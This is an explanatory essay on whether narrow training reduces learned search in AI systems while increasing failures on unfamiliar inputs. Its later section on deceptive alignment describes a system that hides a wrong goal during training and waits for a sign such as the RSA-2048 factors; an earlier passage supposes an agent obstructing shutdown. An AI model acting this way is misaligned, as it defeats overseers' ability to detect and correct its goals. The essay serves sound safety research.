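# Narrow Training and Unfamiliar Inputs: The Trade-off Between Preventing Learned Search and Surviving Distribution Shift

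## What narrow training is meant to prevent and what it leaves open

Engineers build a machine-learning system by choosing a measure of success and running a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the system until it scores well on a supply of examples or practice tasks. In narrow training, this supply covers few tasks, or tasks that vary little in some respect. Some AI safety researchers have proposed narrow training as a precaution, because a system trained on a small range of tasks has less use for general problem-solving machinery, which could end up serving a goal that nobody intended. But the narrower the training, the more of the system's inputs in use will be unfamiliar, and machine-learning systems often fail on unfamiliar inputs.

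Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a toy example of an agent (a program that chooses actions) that learns to find its way through mazes. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in the training mazes happen to be red. The agent then enters mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors.

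In *Utility ≠ Reward*, Vladimir Mikulik (2019) lists three things an agent trained in mazes with red doors might do in new mazes where the doors are blue. It might go to the blue doors, as intended. It might fail to navigate, twitching or walking into walls. Or it might navigate as skillfully as before but always go to something red. The training reward doesn't prevent this last outcome, because reaching a door and reaching a red object earned the same score in every training maze. Nor is the agent corrected by the reward later, because once training stops, the agent's moves depend only on what it learned in training.

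The training distribution is the range of inputs or tasks on which a system trains, together with how often each kind comes up. The deployment distribution is the range the system encounters in use, together with how often each kind comes up there. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift, even if only the frequencies differ. For example, if one training maze in ten thousand had a blue door and half the mazes in use have one, that is a distribution shift even though blue doors are not new. An out-of-distribution input is an input of a kind that training never or almost never covered, so a maze with a blue door is out-of-distribution whether training included no blue doors or one in ten thousand mazes.

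The maze agent's training included little variation in door colour, but it may have included thousands of different layouts. Calling training "narrow" is therefore not very informative unless one specifies in which respect. The agent's trouble comes from the combination of wide variation in one respect and narrow variation in another.

### Rules and search

A trained system can produce good behaviour in more than one way. It may rely on heuristics, which are learned rules that map situations to actions without comparing alternatives. Heuristics are enough for tic-tac-toe, where a short list of rules gives perfect play. Or the system may contain learned search, a procedure that compares possible actions or plans and picks the one that scores best on some objective. Hubinger and his co-authors call a trained model that performs such a search a mesa-optimizer. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite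 of "meta", because the model is an optimizer one level below the training procedure, which is also an optimizer. The term describes the kind of computation the network as a whole carries out, not a separate agent inside it.

The maze agent could work either way. A heuristic version might follow a rule like "at each junction, turn towards the most red in view". A searching version might build a map, trace several routes, score each by whether it ends at something red, and take the best. Both could do well in training, and someone watching only their moves might not be able to tell which was which. This is why Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but does no searching, because its designer did that. They also concede that the field had no general and precise definition of an optimizer,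 which makes it hard to show that a given network is one.

Search with a slightly wrong objective is more worrying than a clumsy rule because the ability to find new actions for new situations, which makes search useful, can also lead to extreme actions that no one saw in training. Another of their examples is a cleaning robot whose objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest dust to get is on the floor, so the robot cleans floors and scores well. In use, it comes across a potted plant, whose soil is a richer source. A robot with a fixed rule for running its nozzle over dusty floorboards would have no particular reason to turn to the plant, but a robot that ranks plans by the dust they yield will go for the soil once it considers doing so.

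### Failing without a goal and failing with the wrong one

The agent that walks into walls and the agent that heads for red objects both earn no reward in the new mazes, but they fail in different ways. The first shows a capability failure, which is incompetent behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs with no coherent wrong goal behind it. The second shows goal misgeneralization, which is competent pursuit of a proxy goal on such inputs. A proxy goal, such as "reach something red" in place of "reach a door", earns high reward in training but differs from the intended goal elsewhere. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made much the same distinction in 2018 and called the two kinds of failure benign and malign, respectively.

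*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) turns the distinction into a formal test. It compares two probabilities for τ, the path an agent takes through its environment. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing a goal, averaged over many candidate goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability of the same path if the agent is a device running a fixed policy, averaged over many candidate policies. Both averages give more weight to candidates that seem more plausible beforehand. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ). In other words, the agent does badly by its makers' standard, but assuming it has a goal explains its behaviour better than assuming it has none.

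That test doesn't examine the agent's internals, so it leaves open whether learned search is involved. *Malign generalization without internal search* gives the example of a simulated lunar lander trained only on red landing pads. The lander does no search and follows three if-then rules. If red ground is to the left, it sets its left thruster to 45 per cent and its right to 50. If red ground is to the right, it reverses those settings, and if red ground is directly below, it sets both to 35. When the pads are blue and a crater is red, the lander will steer capably into the crater.

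In the discussion under the essay, Hubinger granted that simple cases like this exist. He still thought a system would need optimization to become capable enough, across enough situations, to pose a serious risk, though he said he was pretty uncertain. The essay answers that an outer shell of rules could call on very powerful subroutines, some of which search, while the fault stays in the shell. Neither side has demonstrated its claim in a system capable enough to pose a serious risk. But the lander shows that completely preventing learned search would not be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. At most, it would limit how resourcefully a system could pursue the wrong thing.

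A related complaint, from 2020, is that the red-door story contains nothing new. *Why is pseudo-alignment "worse" than other ways ML can fail to generalize?* points out that a dumb classifier trained to pick out doors in the same setting would also learn to pick out red, and would apply that criterion to the new mazes without error. This seems right about the maze. One commenter replied that the danger comes from systems that both search and steer. A thermostat steers a room's temperature without searching, and a program can search without having much effect on the world. A system that does both can plan how to reach an outcome and then bring it about. The commenter expects the two to go together fairly often, because the machinery for complex planning also serves for steering.

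This is also the main reason for ranking goal misgeneralization as the more dangerous failure. According to Langosco and colleagues, an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas a capability failure risks only accidents through incompetence. Mikulik, in *2-D Robustness* (2019), adds that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing the wrong goal might obstruct people trying to shut it down. He proposes measuring robustness along two axes, whether a system's abilities survive a distribution shift and whether its goal does. On this view, more robustness is not always better, because if the system is going to pursue the wrong goal, it may be preferable for its abilities to fail completely.

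A system's confusion can be dangerous when it is driving a car, so "benign" is a poor word for it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing the road outside a crosswalk, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, as Fortune (2019) reported from the investigation, but the system was not designed to account for jaywalkers and could classify an object as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. Euronews (2019) reported that the system switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, could not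 predict her path correctly, and did not determine that it had to brake until 1.3 seconds before it hit her.

The Uber case shows that a system can kill without pursuing a wrong goal, simply because it handles badly a kind of input its makers had not provided for. It is not a pure example of narrow training, since investigators criticized how Uber had designed the system, and Uber had also disabled the emergency braking and relied on the human driver to stop. The harm from a capability failure depends largely on what the system controls at that moment and whether anyone can step in.

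### Where the two risks pull apart

Hubinger and his co-authors expect learned search to become more worthwhile as training tasks become more varied, and they express this in a simple formula. They suggest keeping tasks highly restricted as one way to make learned search less likely. The essay *Tabooing ‘Agent’ for Prosaic Alignment* comes close to stating the whole trade-off. If selection for a limited task goes well, the resulting system should make few errors within the task and almost entirely benign ones outside it. Selection for more general tasks should produce fewer failures overall across a broad domain, but some of the remaining ones may be malign. Narrow training may therefore lower the chance of learned search, but it also raises the share of inputs in use that training did not cover.

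Training can be wide in some respects and narrow in others, so choosing between narrow and wide training does not simply exchange one kind of failure for another. Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to acquire robust abilities. Without that diversity, agents tend to memorize sequences of actions that are useless elsewhere, which leads to capability failure. Second, there must be a proxy goal that goes along with the intended goal in training but diverges from it afterwards. Training on a thousand maze layouts with red doors satisfies both conditions. The varied layouts build skill, but because the doors are always red, training does not expose the proxy. In the same paper, the researchers produced this type of failure in video games, including CoinRun.

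Such training lacks a distinguishing situation, one in which pursuing the proxy goal and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact definition, in which a training task fails to distinguish the goals if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. A maze with one red door and nothing else red fails in this way, and adding a million more such mazes would not make training favour "door" over "red" as the goal. Placing a red ball nearer to the start than the door would make the two goals lead to different behaviour, even though the door is still red. Widening the training distribution can therefore reduce the danger or add to it, depending on whether the new cases make the agent more capable, distinguish between its possible goals,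 or do some of each.

One open question is how narrow training must be, and in which respects, to make learned search unlikely, and how many more failures on unfamiliar inputs come with that narrowness. The other is whether use can be kept as narrow as training, since neither kind of failure on out-of-distribution inputs can occur if the system never receives one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training for complex, open-ended environments cannot cover everything an agent will face there. The prospects look better for a small, closed task, and Hubinger and colleagues note that a slight shift need not matter if it leaves the relevant parts of the task unchanged. But they also observe that people mostly use machine learning to solve new problems, and a system confined to situations it could have met in training can never receive a truly new one.

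## The 2019 case for restricted training tasks, and its cost

The claim that variety makes learned search worthwhile rests on counting the work needed to rule out bad behavior in a given situation. Hubinger and colleagues measure this work in bits of "optimization power". Each bit halves the remaining options, so singling out one policy (a complete rule for how to act) from 1,024 takes ten bits. Training can do this work in advance by tuning the system's heuristics, or the trained system can do it by searching for a good action once it sees what situation it is in.

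Many models in 2019 took far more computing power to train than to run. For those models, Hubinger and his co-authors expected training to do most of the optimization and produce a network of finely tuned heuristics. They expected search to become more advantageous as a system faces more situations, because a heuristic has to work in all of them, while a search only has to find a good action for the current one.

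### When searching pays

Suppose an environment contains N instances, such as mazes, and each one requires a completely different policy. Training applies P bits of optimization power, an amount roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Let x be the number of bits of search that the trained system performs on each instance. Building a system capable of that much search takes f(x) of the P bits, and the remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning heuristics.

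Because no two instances share a policy, training has to divide the tuning among all N of them, so each instance gets (P − f(x))/N. Search needs no such division, since the system can direct all x bits at whichever instance it is facing. The total for each instance is therefore (P − f(x))/N + x, and the model assumes that training arrives at the amount of search that makes this total as large as possible:

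x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x], with f(x) no greater than P

For example, if P = 100 and f(x) = x², each extra bit of search uses more of P than the last. A small increase in x adds the same amount to the total directly, but reduces it by 2x/N times that amount through lost tuning. The two effects balance at x = N/2. Search can't go above 10 bits, though, because f(10) = 100, which uses all of P.

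| Instances (N) | Best amount of search (x*) | Total per instance | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

With two instances, search improves on tuning alone by only 1 per cent, but with twenty it doubles the total, and with a hundred it multiplies it by ten. Hubinger and his co-authors loosely compare this to evolution. Evolution's optimisation is spread over a huge range of circumstances, so plants, which rely on what evolution built into them, have simple policies. Animals with nervous systems can work out much more complicated behaviour from what they perceive.

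The smooth rise in the example comes from the choice of x², under which the first bits of search require very little. Real search may be different, since the paper notes that a large part of a search algorithm might have to be in place before it improves performance at all. If any search requires 50 bits up front, plus x², the best choice is no search up to N = 14, then jumps to about 7 bits at N = 15. This version is more favorable to narrow training, because below the threshold producing search doesn't improve the result. It is also riskier, since adding one more kind of task could cross the threshold. Nobody knows what f looks like for a real training procedure.

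### Objections to the bookkeeping

The same five authors published the argument as a forum post, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), and readers challenged its two most important assumptions in the comments.

One of the model's assumptions is that every instance needs its own policy. A commenter raised the case of pre-training, in which an AI system is trained on very general data so that it can later learn a specific task from a few examples. Pre-training helps more when there are more tasks, which seems to be the opposite of the model's prediction. The commenter tentatively suggested that this is because the tasks don't need completely distinct policies. GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, did well on many tasks with the single policy of predicting text.

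This seems right, and it changes what N means. A thousand mazes that can all be solved by keeping your left hand on the wall count as one instance in the model, however different they look. So the number of tasks in the training distribution is a poor guide to how strongly training favors search, unless one also knows how many different policies those tasks require. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that N is vague in a related way. One environment might keep the same broad features and randomize the details, while another contains two very different families of similar cases, and it isn't clear which has the larger N. The paper's solution is to vary diversity at one level and hold the others fixed.

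The other assumption is that f doesn't depend on N, meaning that building a searcher takes about the same effort however varied its surroundings. The stated justification is that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same everywhere. One reader called this "blatantly false" for anything short of an idealized, all-purpose optimizer. A practical search relies on knowledge of its domain, which training has to supply. For instance, finding the longest route through a network is easy if the links never form a loop and very hard in general, so a searcher built for loop-free networks can be much simpler or faster than one built for all networks.

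This disagreement matters a great deal. Suppose the cost of search rises in proportion to the number of instances, say f(x) = N·x²/10, which matches the earlier example at N = 10. Then N cancels out, and the best amount of search is 5 bits at any level of variety up to N = 40. Beyond that, the budget no longer covers 5 bits, and the best amount falls. Under this assumption, variety would not favor search at all. One of the post's authors granted that the cost must vary somewhat, but suspected that environments differ mainly in how much optimization they demand, and much less in how hard a given amount of it is to build. The critic reported having the opposite intuition "quite strongly", and they did not resolve the disagreement.

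A third complaint concerned the units. Most machine-learning systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers inside a network to reduce its error, and a reader asked how many halvings that amounts to. Another reader suggested counting the share of all possible networks that do at least as well as the trained one. If one in 1,024 does, training has supplied ten bits. This defines the quantity, but it would be hard to measure for a large network.

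In the model, a bit of search is also worth as much as a bit of tuning. But as one commenter objected, search only carries over to new situations if the system can correctly determine its options, what they would lead to, and how good those results would be. The paper's leading examples, chess and Go, make this look easier than it usually is. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that plays both, searches with a procedure its programmers wrote and simulates each move using the exact rules of the game. Programs for the video games Dota and StarCraft had no such perfect simulator to plan with, and the commenter noted that the teams behind them relied on training instead.

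That commenter went further and argued that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance. Another reader replied with a game that seems to rule this out. Players take turns adding an A or a B to a string of text, and after each turn they replace the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled version that looks random. After ten turns, the string's first binary digit decides the winner. No rule of thumb can help a player choose a letter, so the player has to try the possible continuations. The first commenter agreed and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not yet define them. The disagreement is therefore about which tasks resemble the hash game, and settling it requires experiments on trained systems.

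### Many narrow systems instead of one broad one

Hubinger and colleagues devote one short paragraph to their proposal to restrict training tasks, and say only that it "might" work. Restricting tasks conflicts with the demand for AI systems that can do many things. Their answer draws on Eric Drexler's model of AI development, Comprehensive AI Services, in which many separate services together offer everything that one general system would.

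In Drexler's model, as they describe it, general-purpose learning programs keep getting more powerful, but people use them to build services. Some of these services build other services, and each chain ends in a service for one specific task. People take part at every layer, which gives them many chances to intervene. The idea is to optimize very hard during training so that the product performs well in a limited domain without doing open-ended optimization of its own.

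The 2019 paper says this might be possible "while still remaining competitive", and the toy model gives some idea of what that would take. With twenty instances and f(x) = x² as before, a single system trained on all of them with P = 100 relies entirely on search and achieves 10 bits on each. If ten services take two instances each and split the same training budget, each service does little searching (x* = 1) but achieves only 5.5 bits per instance. Bringing every service up to 10 bits takes 19 bits of training each, or 190 in total. For a hundred instances, fifty services need 950 bits, while the single searching system still needs only 100. These figures depend on the doubtful assumption that no two instances share a policy, but they show why a developer who wants to cover a wide range of tasks with little training might not choose services.

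Services could also turn out to contain learned search. Hubinger and his co-authors say it might appear in the final service or in an intermediate one that produces other services. The intermediate service looks like the bigger worry, because designing systems for many purposes is not a narrow task.

A collection of narrow services may still face a wide range of conditions. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Hubinger described a scenario from Paul Christiano in which society has put many models in charge of different things. One model starts pursuing the wrong goal, and its behaviour puts the others in situations unlike any in their training, which makes them more likely to fail too. If the services in Drexler's model depend on one another's output, each service's behaviour affects the inputs that the others receive in deployment.

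### General search from a single maze

Narrow training can produce search even when the training task never varies, because a search procedure can be a shorter program than a memorised answer. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that receives a maze and has to output a path through it, with just one maze in the training environment. If the route has 10,000 two-way junctions, a list of every turn takes 10,000 bits. A general procedure for solving any maze takes a few lines of code, however long the maze is. Training that favours short programs might therefore select the general procedure, producing a system that can solve every maze after training on only one.

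The paper gives some reasons to think that training favours short programs. Engineers sometimes add explicit penalties for complexity, and neural networks appear to lean towards simple functions even without them. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger added an argument from "double descent", an effect in which a network's performance on new data first worsens and then improves again as training continues past the point where it fits its training data perfectly. He takes this to mean that longer training selects the simplest solution that fits the data, while shorter training stops at the first one it finds. If he is right, training a narrow system for a very long time would work against the purpose of keeping it narrow. He also said that he had no strong results showing that search is simple in the sense that matters for real networks.

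The main weakness of the maze example is that a short program can take a long time to run. A table of answers is huge but quick to use, while a search is compact but slow because it has to generate and compare options. *Risks from Learned Optimization* therefore suggests that penalizing length favours search and penalizing running time disfavours it. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) uses this point to challenge the whole argument from simplicity. In most modern deep learning, the network performs a fixed amount of computation for each output, and training doesn't strongly favour the shortest description. The essay concludes that under those conditions training is much less likely to produce search than people commonly believe, though it acknowledges that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent selects for.

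The maze example therefore shows that training on a single task can produce search, but not that this is common. It also suggests that developers who want to avoid search should consider more than the range of tasks. Limiting running time might help as much as limiting tasks, and a narrow task with a long, structured solution may be riskier than one with a short solution.

Some narrow tasks may also involve search because they involve people. People often choose by comparing options, so a system that has to predict their behaviour might need machinery for comparing options, which it could then use for its own choices. In the forum discussion, one commenter thought this was not implausible for judging criminal cases or writing fiction, either of which could be a system's only training task, but called the argument even more speculative than the rest.

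### What narrow data leave undecided

Narrow training has a drawback if the system does search, because it does less than broad training to determine what the system searches for. Hubinger and his co-authors call this problem unidentifiability, and the red doors are an example. Many goals can fit the training data equally well, but only one is intended, so if training selects among them roughly at random, it will usually select a wrong one.

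Hubinger said on AXRP that when two systems behave identically in training, the training procedure's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) determine which one it produces. These biases may not favour the goal the designers intended. According to the paper, several wrong goals will probably be simpler to represent than the right one in most cases, if only because there are so many more of them.

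Information in the data isn't always enough either. In another of the paper's examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the system earns reward when the lamp is lit. The delay shows that the reward depends on the lamp, because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press. Yet a system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. Training selects systems by their behavior, so it won't favor the second unless it includes a situation where the two would act differently, such as one where the button is disconnected but a wall switch turns on the lamp.

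Broad training may help correct the goal, since more variety means more situations in which a proxy goal and the intended goal favor different actions. But the same section of the paper also gives a reason to expect broad training to favor proxies. Working out how each action affects the intended goal takes computation, and a good proxy avoids much of it. Humans, for example, avoid pain directly, while a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. The more complex the environment, the more computation a proxy saves, and the more potential proxies the environment contains.

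Training selects against these proxies only in situations where they lead the system to do worse than the intended goal would. Even a deliberate effort to supply such situations is unlikely to succeed if the intended goal is complicated. Suppose that training finds goals with short descriptions more easily than goals with long ones. An intended goal that takes ten bits to describe could have up to 1,023 easier alternatives, and one that takes twenty bits could have more than a million. To ensure that the system learns the intended goal, the training distribution would have to include, for each easier goal, a situation where that goal leads the system to do worse.

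### A calculation with invented numbers

The two halves of the argument pull in different directions, and a rough formula shows how they combine. Let q be the share of inputs in use that are unfamiliar, s the chance that the system contains learned search, and m the chance that a searching system has the wrong goal. Let G be the harm when such a system pursues its wrong goal on an unfamiliar input, and F the harm from an ordinary failure. The average harm per input is then

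harm = q[s·m·G + (1 − s·m)·F]

The formula assumes that familiar inputs are harmless and, too pessimistically, that the system fails on every unfamiliar one. If a system pursues a wrong goal by fixed rules, like the lunar lander that steers into a red crater, the formula counts that as an ordinary failure. The example below uses G = 100 and F = 1, so one capable pursuit of the wrong goal is as bad as a hundred ordinary failures. These and all later values are made up.

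| Training | q | s | m | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.695 |
| Middling | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.08 |
| Broad | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.198 |
| Broad, goal not corrected | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.733 |
| Narrow, with use restricted too | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.035 |

Moderately varied training is the worst option, because it is varied enough to make search likely but not enough to do much to correct the goal or cover the inputs the system will meet. A developer who slightly broadens a narrow system's training to make it more robust could therefore make matters worse at first.

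Broad training does better than narrow training in the third row, but only because the broad system receives a tenth as many unfamiliar inputs. It does more harm on each one, an average of 9.9 against 3.5. Its advantage also depends on its goal. Narrow training does better if m for the broad system is above about 0.38, which is why the fourth row is slightly worse than the first. Two people who agree on every other number could therefore recommend opposite kinds of training if one believes that variety corrects goals and the other believes that it mostly adds proxies.

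The result for narrow training depends just as heavily on s. The single maze is a reason to doubt that narrow training keeps search down to 5 per cent. If s is 20 per cent, narrow training is slightly worse than middling training. At 50 per cent its harm is 5.15, the highest figure of all, because a system that searches for the wrong goal would meet unfamiliar inputs a fifth of the time. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to make search less likely, but also to push any search that does arise towards proxies, because these are quicker to compute with. In the formula, the penalty lowers s and raises m.

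The result also depends on how harmful a capable failure is. If G were equal to F, harm would equal q, and the broadest training would always be best. Middling training becomes worse than narrow once G passes about 8. The formula also uses one value of G for every system, though a broadly trained system can presumably do more damage. If its wrong-goal failures were four times as harmful as the narrow system's, with G at 400, its harm would rise to 0.738, making it more harmful than the narrow system. An average is also a poor guide if some failures are beyond repair, because no number of avoided small failures makes up for one of those. On AXRP, Hubinger described the real problem as actions so bad that the usual ways of noticing and correcting a mistake no longer work.

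The last row, which has the lowest harm in the table, describes the same narrow system as the first row, except that its operators let in one unfamiliar input per hundred instead of twenty. Narrow training causes less harm than broad training here as long as operators keep q below about 0.057. The formula doesn't count the work the system has to turn down to keep q that low.

Keeping q low is also difficult. Filan asked Hubinger why developers can't just train a system on the distribution it will meet in use. Hubinger answered that the standard guarantees assume that training and use draw on the same unchanging distribution, which in practice they don't, if only because the date advances and the world changes. Continuing to train the system during use doesn't remove the problem, because the system must respond to each new input before it can be corrected, relying only on what it learned from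 past data.

### A system that looks for the difference

The formula assumes that unfamiliar inputs turn up by chance, at some rate q, and that a wrong goal does its damage when they do. In 2019, Hubinger and his co-authors described a hypothetical case, which they called deceptive alignment, where this is false. In this case, a system has a wrong goal, can work out that it is in training, and expects training to alter its goal if it performs badly. Its best strategy is to do what the designers want until the danger of alteration has passed.

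The 2019 paper's example is a robot on a small grid. The designers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. There are five rounds, and training can alter the robot only after the first two. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the other three. Its behaviour can change in the third round even if nothing there looks unusual, because it only has to know which round it is in.

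For such a system, q is the wrong quantity. The system can use any sign that training is over, and Hubinger and colleagues list some that would be very hard to remove, including how long the system has been running, how many memories it has built up, and whether its programmers can still correct it. Designers could try to imitate these signs in training, but they would have to imitate all of them convincingly, while the system has to recognize only one real difference. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. In the scenario, nobody can yet find the primes, but anyone who has them can check them by multiplication. A system could behave well until it came across the primes, confident that its trainers could not have put them there. Even a robot that can't tell one round from another would reach B more often on average by sometimes going for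 B than by always going to A.

The possibility of deception most weakens the case for the restricted narrow system, which looked safest. If that system has a one in a thousand chance of being deceptive, and a deceptive system pursues its own goal on every input in use, then with G at 100 this adds 0.1 to the harm, nearly three times the 0.035 in the table. For broad training, the low value of m rests on the assumption that distinguishing situations would expose and correct a wrong goal. But a deceptive system does as its designers wish in those situations, so its good behaviour there is no evidence about its goal.

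Narrow training might still help by making deception less likely to arise. According to the paper, deception requires, among other things, that the system have a goal extending beyond the current round of training and some idea of what training is selecting for. A system trained on short, separate tasks has less opportunity to develop such a long-term goal. To keep a system from learning what training selects for, Hubinger and his co-authors suggest limiting its access to information about its training objective, though they question how far this is possible. For example, a program that forecasts technology shares might forecast better with data on the current state of AI, but it could also learn from that data what kind of system it is.

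## Small transformers trained on narrow and wide ranges of regression tasks

According to the 2019 formula, a general procedure becomes worth having once training covers enough tasks that require different behaviour. This is hard to check in large systems, but researchers have run a related experiment many times on small transformers, the type of neural network used in today's language models. The tasks are linear regression problems, which involve fitting weights to data so that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Statisticians can calculate the best possible predictions for these tasks, so researchers can tell whether a network relies on memorized training tasks or on a method that also works for new ones.

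Each task is a hidden set of weights. With weights 2 and −1, for example, the input is a pair of numbers and the output is twice the first minus the second, so (1, 0) gives 2 and (0, 1) gives −1. The network receives these two examples and must predict the output for (3, 1), which is 5. The next prompt uses different weights. The network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same between prompts, so it must infer the new weights from the examples in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

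*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) showed that a transformer can infer 20 regression weights from examples in its prompt when every training prompt uses a new random set of weights. After 40 examples, its average squared error was below 0.001. The best match among the 32 million sets used in training would have left an error of about 0.2, so the network cannot have been relying on memory. The question for narrow training is what happens when there are far fewer sets of weights.

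### Memorising tasks or solving them

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a fixed number of tasks, M. Each task had its own set of eight weights, drawn at random from a normal distribution. A prompt contained up to 16 examples with random noise in the outputs. The inputs and noise were new in every prompt, but the weights always came from the same M sets.

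The researchers compared the trained network with two estimators. The discrete estimator (dMMSE in the paper) can only mix the M training tasks. It gives each known set of weights wᵢ a share proportional to

exp(−Σ(y − wᵢ·x)² / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over the examples in the prompt and σ² is the variance of the noise. A task that fits the examples badly gets almost no share. Ridge regression ignores the list of training tasks and fits weights directly to the examples, pulling them slightly towards zero:

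w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X holds the example inputs, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose each task has a single weight, which is 1 or 3 in the training tasks and 5 in a new task, and the noise variance is 0.25. If every example from the new task has input 1 and output 5, the discrete estimator, which relies on memory of the training weights, estimates 3 however many examples it gets. Ridge regression estimates 4 after one example, 4.7 after four and 4.9 after sixteen. But if the hidden weight is 3, the discrete estimator gets it almost exactly right after one example, while ridge regression estimates 2.4.

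With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers of Raventós and colleagues closely matched the discrete estimator. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression and did much better than the discrete estimator on new tasks. To test whether there was a real switch, the researchers gave the networks more prompts per task without adding tasks. In their eight-layer base model, the effect of the extra prompts reversed somewhere between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768). The extra prompts pushed the network towards memorising its training tasks just below that threshold and towards ridge regression above it.

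The result above the threshold is odd because the discrete estimator achieves the lowest possible training error for any finite list of tasks. A network that behaves like ridge regression therefore does slightly worse in training than it could. The researchers also tested a version of the discrete estimator that blurred each remembered task by the best possible amount. The network still beat it on new tasks, so blurred memory doesn't explain the result.

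The threshold depends on the network as well as the tasks. A smaller, four-layer model had its threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks. Making this model wider or deeper raised the threshold, while making the base model wider had no effect. Up to a point, a network with more capacity may be able to memorise more tasks before a general method takes over. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered the threshold but also worsened performance. The lower threshold fits Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that pressure towards simple solutions favours general procedures. A developer who finds a number of tasks that keeps one network specialised can't assume that the same number will work for another.

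More complicated tasks raise the threshold too, but only moderately. It was roughly 2^14, 2^15 and 2^16 for tasks with 8, 16 and 32 weights, or about 2,000 tasks per weight. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey et al., 2025) derives the same proportional growth mathematically for a simplified transformer. In that model, the switch comes at one task per weight instead of 2,000, perhaps because the model has far less capacity to memorise. With fewer tasks than weights, some directions of variation never occur in training. To do equally well on new tasks, a pure memoriser would need a number of training tasks that grows exponentially with the number of weights.

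### An analogue of search, without a goal

Ridge regression is only an analogue of learned search, although *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) borrows the 2019 term "mesa-optimization" for this setting. The paper hypothesizes that a transformer trained to predict the next item in a sequence reduces its error on the examples in the prompt through a series of small adjustments, although nobody programmed it to. Such a procedure has an objective only in the thin sense that it looks for weights that fit. It doesn't choose between actions or work towards an outcome in the world. Ridge regression doesn't even need to compare alternatives, because the formula gives the answer directly.

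The regression experiments can therefore test whether variety in training causes a general method to replace stored answers, which is one part of the 2019 argument, but they can't show that the general method would be dangerous.

### Training for longer on few tasks

Even below the threshold, a network may learn the general method for a while and then lose it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on tasks with eight weights. By the end of training, networks trained on up to 128 tasks behaved like the discrete estimator, and those trained on 362 or more behaved like ridge regression. But with 16 to 128 tasks, error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again as training continued.

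The paper explains this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity that changes over training. Its formula comes from Bayesian statistics and compares a simple solution with one that is more accurate but more complex. After n training samples, the complex solution becomes preferable once

ln(n)/n < (difference in error) / (difference in complexity)

With an error difference of 0.01 and a complexity difference of 10 (both invented), this happens at about 9,100 samples. Halving the error difference delays it to about 19,800. Adding tasks also delays it, because a longer list shrinks the memorised solution's advantage over ridge regression and makes that solution more complex. The formula doesn't fully fit the experiments. It implies that the memorised solution should always replace ridge regression eventually, but networks above the threshold never left ridge regression, and Carroll and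 colleagues could not say why.

Other work supports this order of events. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports the same shift from general method to memory in regression, in a classification task and in guessing the mix of balls in an urn. The time before memory took over grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) describes a setting where each task is a different mix of symbols. The general predictor is available early, but the specialised one emerges only after the symbols seen in training outnumber the parameters needed to describe their source. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), error on test data rises during training with 10 tasks but falls steadily with 100.

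This result can be reconciled with Hubinger's suggestion on AXRP that longer training selects simpler solutions, because he was comparing solutions that all fit the training data, and ridge regression doesn't fit a short list of tasks as well as memorisation does. But in these experiments, a developer who wants a specialised system has to both restrict the tasks and train for long enough. Stopping early, a common precaution against memorisation, could leave the system with the general method.

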